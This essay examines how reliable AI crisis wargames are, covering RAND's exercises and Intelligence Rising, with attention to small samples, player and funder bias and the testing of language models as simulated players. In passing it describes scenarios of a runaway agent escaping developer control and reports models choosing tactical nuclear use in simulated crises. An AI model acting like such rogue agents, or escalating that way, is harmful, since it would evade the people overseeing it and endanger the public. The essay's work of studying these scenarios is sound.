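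*Wargame of Drones* describes an experiment in which national security professionals played a crisis over an aircraft that was shot down. It was a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. The study argues that drones limit escalation in ways that crewed aircraft cannot. It also checks the games' results with a survey experiment, which varies the scenario for people who answer questions instead of playing.

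Other researchers also try to use comparable groups of players. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) describes a game that researchers had taken around the world for two years to compare behaviour across countries. Its players came from industry, government, academia and the military, and acted as a national security cabinet. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports on a series of wargames about AI and nuclear crises. The researchers treated these as an experiment and used players with at least ten years of national security experience.

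No one seems to have published a controlled comparison of this kind for the exercises for AI developers and officials. The AI Futures Project's variants with a worried US government and a worried Chinese government came closest, but only one run of each is known.

A useful experiment would have half the groups of officials learn about a runaway agent from its developer and half from a journalist, with everything else the same. Suppose, using invented figures, that three of ten groups in the first condition want to shut the developer's models down, compared with eight of ten in the second. If the source made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction only about 3.5% of the time. At RAND's usual group size and session length, the 20 groups would take 400 to 640 hours of players' time. That seems feasible for RAND, which had already run its AGI exercises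 52 times when Girven counted them.

### Ten groups or 119 people

RAND counts 119 participants in Viral Uplift, but they played in ten groups. People in the same room persuade one another, so the sample size for the groups' recommendations is ten in Viral Uplift and four in Robot Insurgency.

A game run with four groups can make a point seem more widely shared than it is, or miss a problem altogether. If half of all possible groups would raise a certain point, it would come up in all four runs one time in 16. If one group in four would raise a certain problem, there is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that none of the four would. The warning about telephones came up in one run, so RAND could easily have missed it.

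The four groups were also not fully independent, because RAND used earlier runs to adjust the scenario and "sharpen the discussion". This probably improved the later sessions. But if one group's worry influenced the next group's briefing, hearing the same worry from the next group is weaker confirmation of it.

Running a game many more times would reduce the effect of chance but not any bias in the game's design. In Intelligence Rising, no team that had transformative AI delayed its deployment over imminent safety concerns. Suppose that a team faced this choice in 40 of the 43 runs. If the runs were independent and teams delayed more than about 7% of the time, there would be at least a 95% chance of seeing at least one delay. So delay is probably rare in this game under its rules and with these three facilitators, but that is weak evidence of how a real company's board would act.

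RAND plans to look for trends once it has run one scenario enough times, and then to judge which policies would be best. More runs would show fairly reliably what the kind of people RAND invites recommend in a RAND scenario, but not whether those recommendations would work, because the script never tests them.

Parson warns that vivid experiences make people too confident in the lessons of a few games. He adds that decision-makers also trust the lessons of memorable historical events too much, though these are very small samples too. A minister who has played three games about AI crises may therefore be no worse off than one who keeps thinking about a single real crisis, provided the games differed from one another.

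### Who plays, who pays and who writes

The people RAND invited to Robot Insurgency included officials who had expressed interest in AI, even if their latest job had little to do with it. Intelligence Rising's organisers ran 22 paid workshops, and groups that pay for a workshop on AI catastrophe probably already take the subject seriously. This makes it hard to tell how much of the players' concern came from the exercises.

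The bias may not matter for every finding. A sceptic might agree that the government needs people who can test a model, but reject a back channel to Beijing about rogue agents. Organisers could check this by asking players before the game how likely they think a serious AI accident is, then reporting whether the more worried players made different recommendations from the less worried ones.

Players can also have professional reasons to distort an exercise. Parson notes that participants who have established positions and know one another from work may refuse to accept the premise, use the game to support a view they hold outside it, or withhold information. All of these problems could affect an exercise with AI developers, whose staff might insist that their company would never have lost control of the agents. Parson thinks a long, critical debriefing can help because it lets participants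 challenge the game's design and each other's conduct.

The organisers have the most opportunities to influence the result. For Robot Insurgency, RAND wrote the scenario, chose the players, decided which issues mattered most and had its own staff review the report. RAND discloses all of this, but an analyst who helped write a scenario about attribution will easily notice when players discuss attribution. An easy check would be to give the notes to outside analysts who do not know RAND's conclusions.

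The donors behind Robot Insurgency included Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Longview and Founders Pledge. Several of them have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, but donors can still affect which questions a centre has the money to study. A scenario in which AGI does not arrive and the government has wasted billions preparing for it would also be worth playing, but might be harder to fund.

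Poor records make it difficult to correct any of these biases later. Intelligence Rising's facilitators completed forms for 17 of the 43 runs, with ratings for eleven themes, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. Counts from those forms would be better evidence than a statement that something happened "often", though facilitators may have been more likely to complete a form after a memorable game.

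### Whether players change their minds

No published work appears to have measured whether an AI exercise changed its players' beliefs, or whether any change lasted. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players arrive with some confidence in their views about AI progress and come to appreciate how uncertain it is. This is the facilitators' impression. The organisers also surveyed players, but they don't seem to have made the results public.

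Evidence that a game changed players' minds would not show that their new beliefs were correct. Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave Intelligence Rising a fast timetable so that players would conclude that AI progress might be faster than they had expected. The timetable proved more accurate than the designers had intended, but they couldn't have known it would. The same method could have taught players something false.

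A before-and-after survey is easy to organise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of identical surveys given before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if its development went unimpeded, how confident people were in their estimates, and how high a global priority the subject should be. The paper matched both surveys for 89 people.

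The organisers of an AI exercise could use the same questions, which take a few minutes to answer. Comparing the players with the audience of a talk would help show what playing adds. But a survey on the same day can't show whether an effect lasts, so players would have to answer again months later. Soares also co-wrote the book, so someone who wanted to persuade people helped measure whether they had changed their minds. Many exercises have the same weakness.

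Policy changes are even harder to trace to an exercise. A ministry may adopt a recommendation because its officials played a game, because a real incident frightened them, or because they already supported the idea. Organisers could at least ask players' agencies after a year which plans they changed and when work on those changes started. Girven asks whether institutions can learn faster than the technologies they build, but his counts of runs and player hours measure only participation.

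### Preparation and prediction

Defenders of wargames reply that much of this criticism mistakes their purpose. A War on the Rocks article on military wargaming says that people use wargames to explore how people decide under stress, in competition and with incomplete information, and that the games are not predictive models and don't produce statistically significant forecasts. On this view, AI exercises should prepare people for a crisis, and a scenario that never happens can still do this.

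The reply is convincing that a scenario does not have to be likely for an exercise to be useful. A fire drill helps even if the real fire starts in a different room from the one named in the drill. But the claim that an exercise prepares people is also a prediction that they will do better in a real crisis than they would have done without it. Organisers should be able to provide some evidence for that prediction.

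The best-known historical evidence is encouraging but does not transfer easily to AI. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that the US Naval War College had gamed the war with Japan so thoroughly that only kamikaze tactics surprised him, according to the Hoover Institution. This was one commander's recollection. The college had also gamed that war for about two decades, whereas most AI exercises last an afternoon and many players attend only once.

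Japan's navy also held games before its battles. According to a study Parson cites, rigged games misled senior Japanese leaders into approving the Battle of Midway, which Japan lost badly. A game can therefore lead decision-makers into a mistake. Parson also mentions a US Air Force game whose director concluded that the United States could use nuclear weapons selectively against the Soviet Union without starting a general nuclear war.

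Even games with the right players may not change what a government does. The Hoover Institution describes the Sigma games, which ran from 1962 to 1967 and included very influential players in 1964. That year's games, about Vietnam, gave little reason to expect that bombing the North would win the war, yet the United States began a long bombing campaign in 1965. The pandemic games that Dougherty recalls had a similar problem.

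A flawed exercise can also teach participants mistaken rules of thumb, which ARI, a US policy group, calls "negative learning". An official who has played Two Moonshots might expect a company with a major breakthrough to call Washington, but in the Medicare case, news of the break-in took 84 days to reach the Australian government. ARI's *Midway to Milliseconds* recommends a US defence centre for crisis simulation that would set formal measures of whether wargames work.

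A simple measure for AI exercises would be how long a warning takes to reach someone with the authority to act. Organisers could send an unannounced test message to several agencies that had taken part in an exercise and to similar agencies that had not, then compare the times. There is plenty of room for improvement, since staff at Services Australia needed almost 36 hours just to find OpenAI's email.

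The defenders' reply also does little to help governments decide what to fund. A government can't afford everything on RAND's lists, and choosing between shutdown switches for robots and better disease surveillance requires some view of which crisis is more likely. Mengesha and colleagues' approach avoids part of this problem by favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios. But somebody still has to choose the scenarios, and if all of them involved a rogue agent, shutdown switches would look very useful.

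### Language models as players and analysts

Language models could make large experiments much easier to run. War on the Rocks notes that they allow hundreds of runs in hours, while dozens of games with human players might take months. However, the models may not play enough like people for the results to be useful.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the responses of 107 national security experts with those of simulated players run by language models in a wargame about escalation in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and models agreed considerably, but their play also differed significantly, both quantitatively and qualitatively. The study used models that are now old, so the size of the differences may have changed. Comparison with human players is still the right test of simulated players, and researchers would have to repeat it for each new model and scenario.

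Later results show that models' behavior depends heavily on a game's design. Kenneth Payne found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. In League and Dawson's game about Red and Blue, models did so only after one side received an explicit objective. Payne's game also gave the models a menu of moves, while League and Dawson let them describe their own, and nobody yet knows which difference mattered. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with a single model that would vary the objective and the type of move separately. Automation may also have an effect. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, cites a 2021 study that found nuclear use more likely in wargames with heavy computer automation.

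Repeating a game with the same model doesn't remove the model's biases. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. They also found that models sometimes repeat what happened in history. In a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the situation was. A model playing an AI crisis might similarly follow a well-known published scenario such as AI 2027, and the organisers could mistake this for an independent result.

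A model may be an unreliable substitute for Chinese officials, who are hard to recruit. War on the Rocks cites research showing that models give more favourable answers about a government with strong control of the press when users write in that country's language. A model playing China might therefore behave differently in Mandarin and in English, and the organisers would have no Chinese players to tell them which was more realistic. They could still use a model to find moves that the human players had overlooked, as long as nobody treated those moves as evidence of what Beijing would do.

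The use of models to analyse notes has received less attention. RAND reviewed its AI tool's summary of the notes from the 26 economic games, but a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell what it left out. RAND could have two analysts analyse the same notes without the tool and publish how often their findings matched the tool's. To test the tool further, it could add an important objection to the notes from one game and check whether the objection appears in the summary of all 26.
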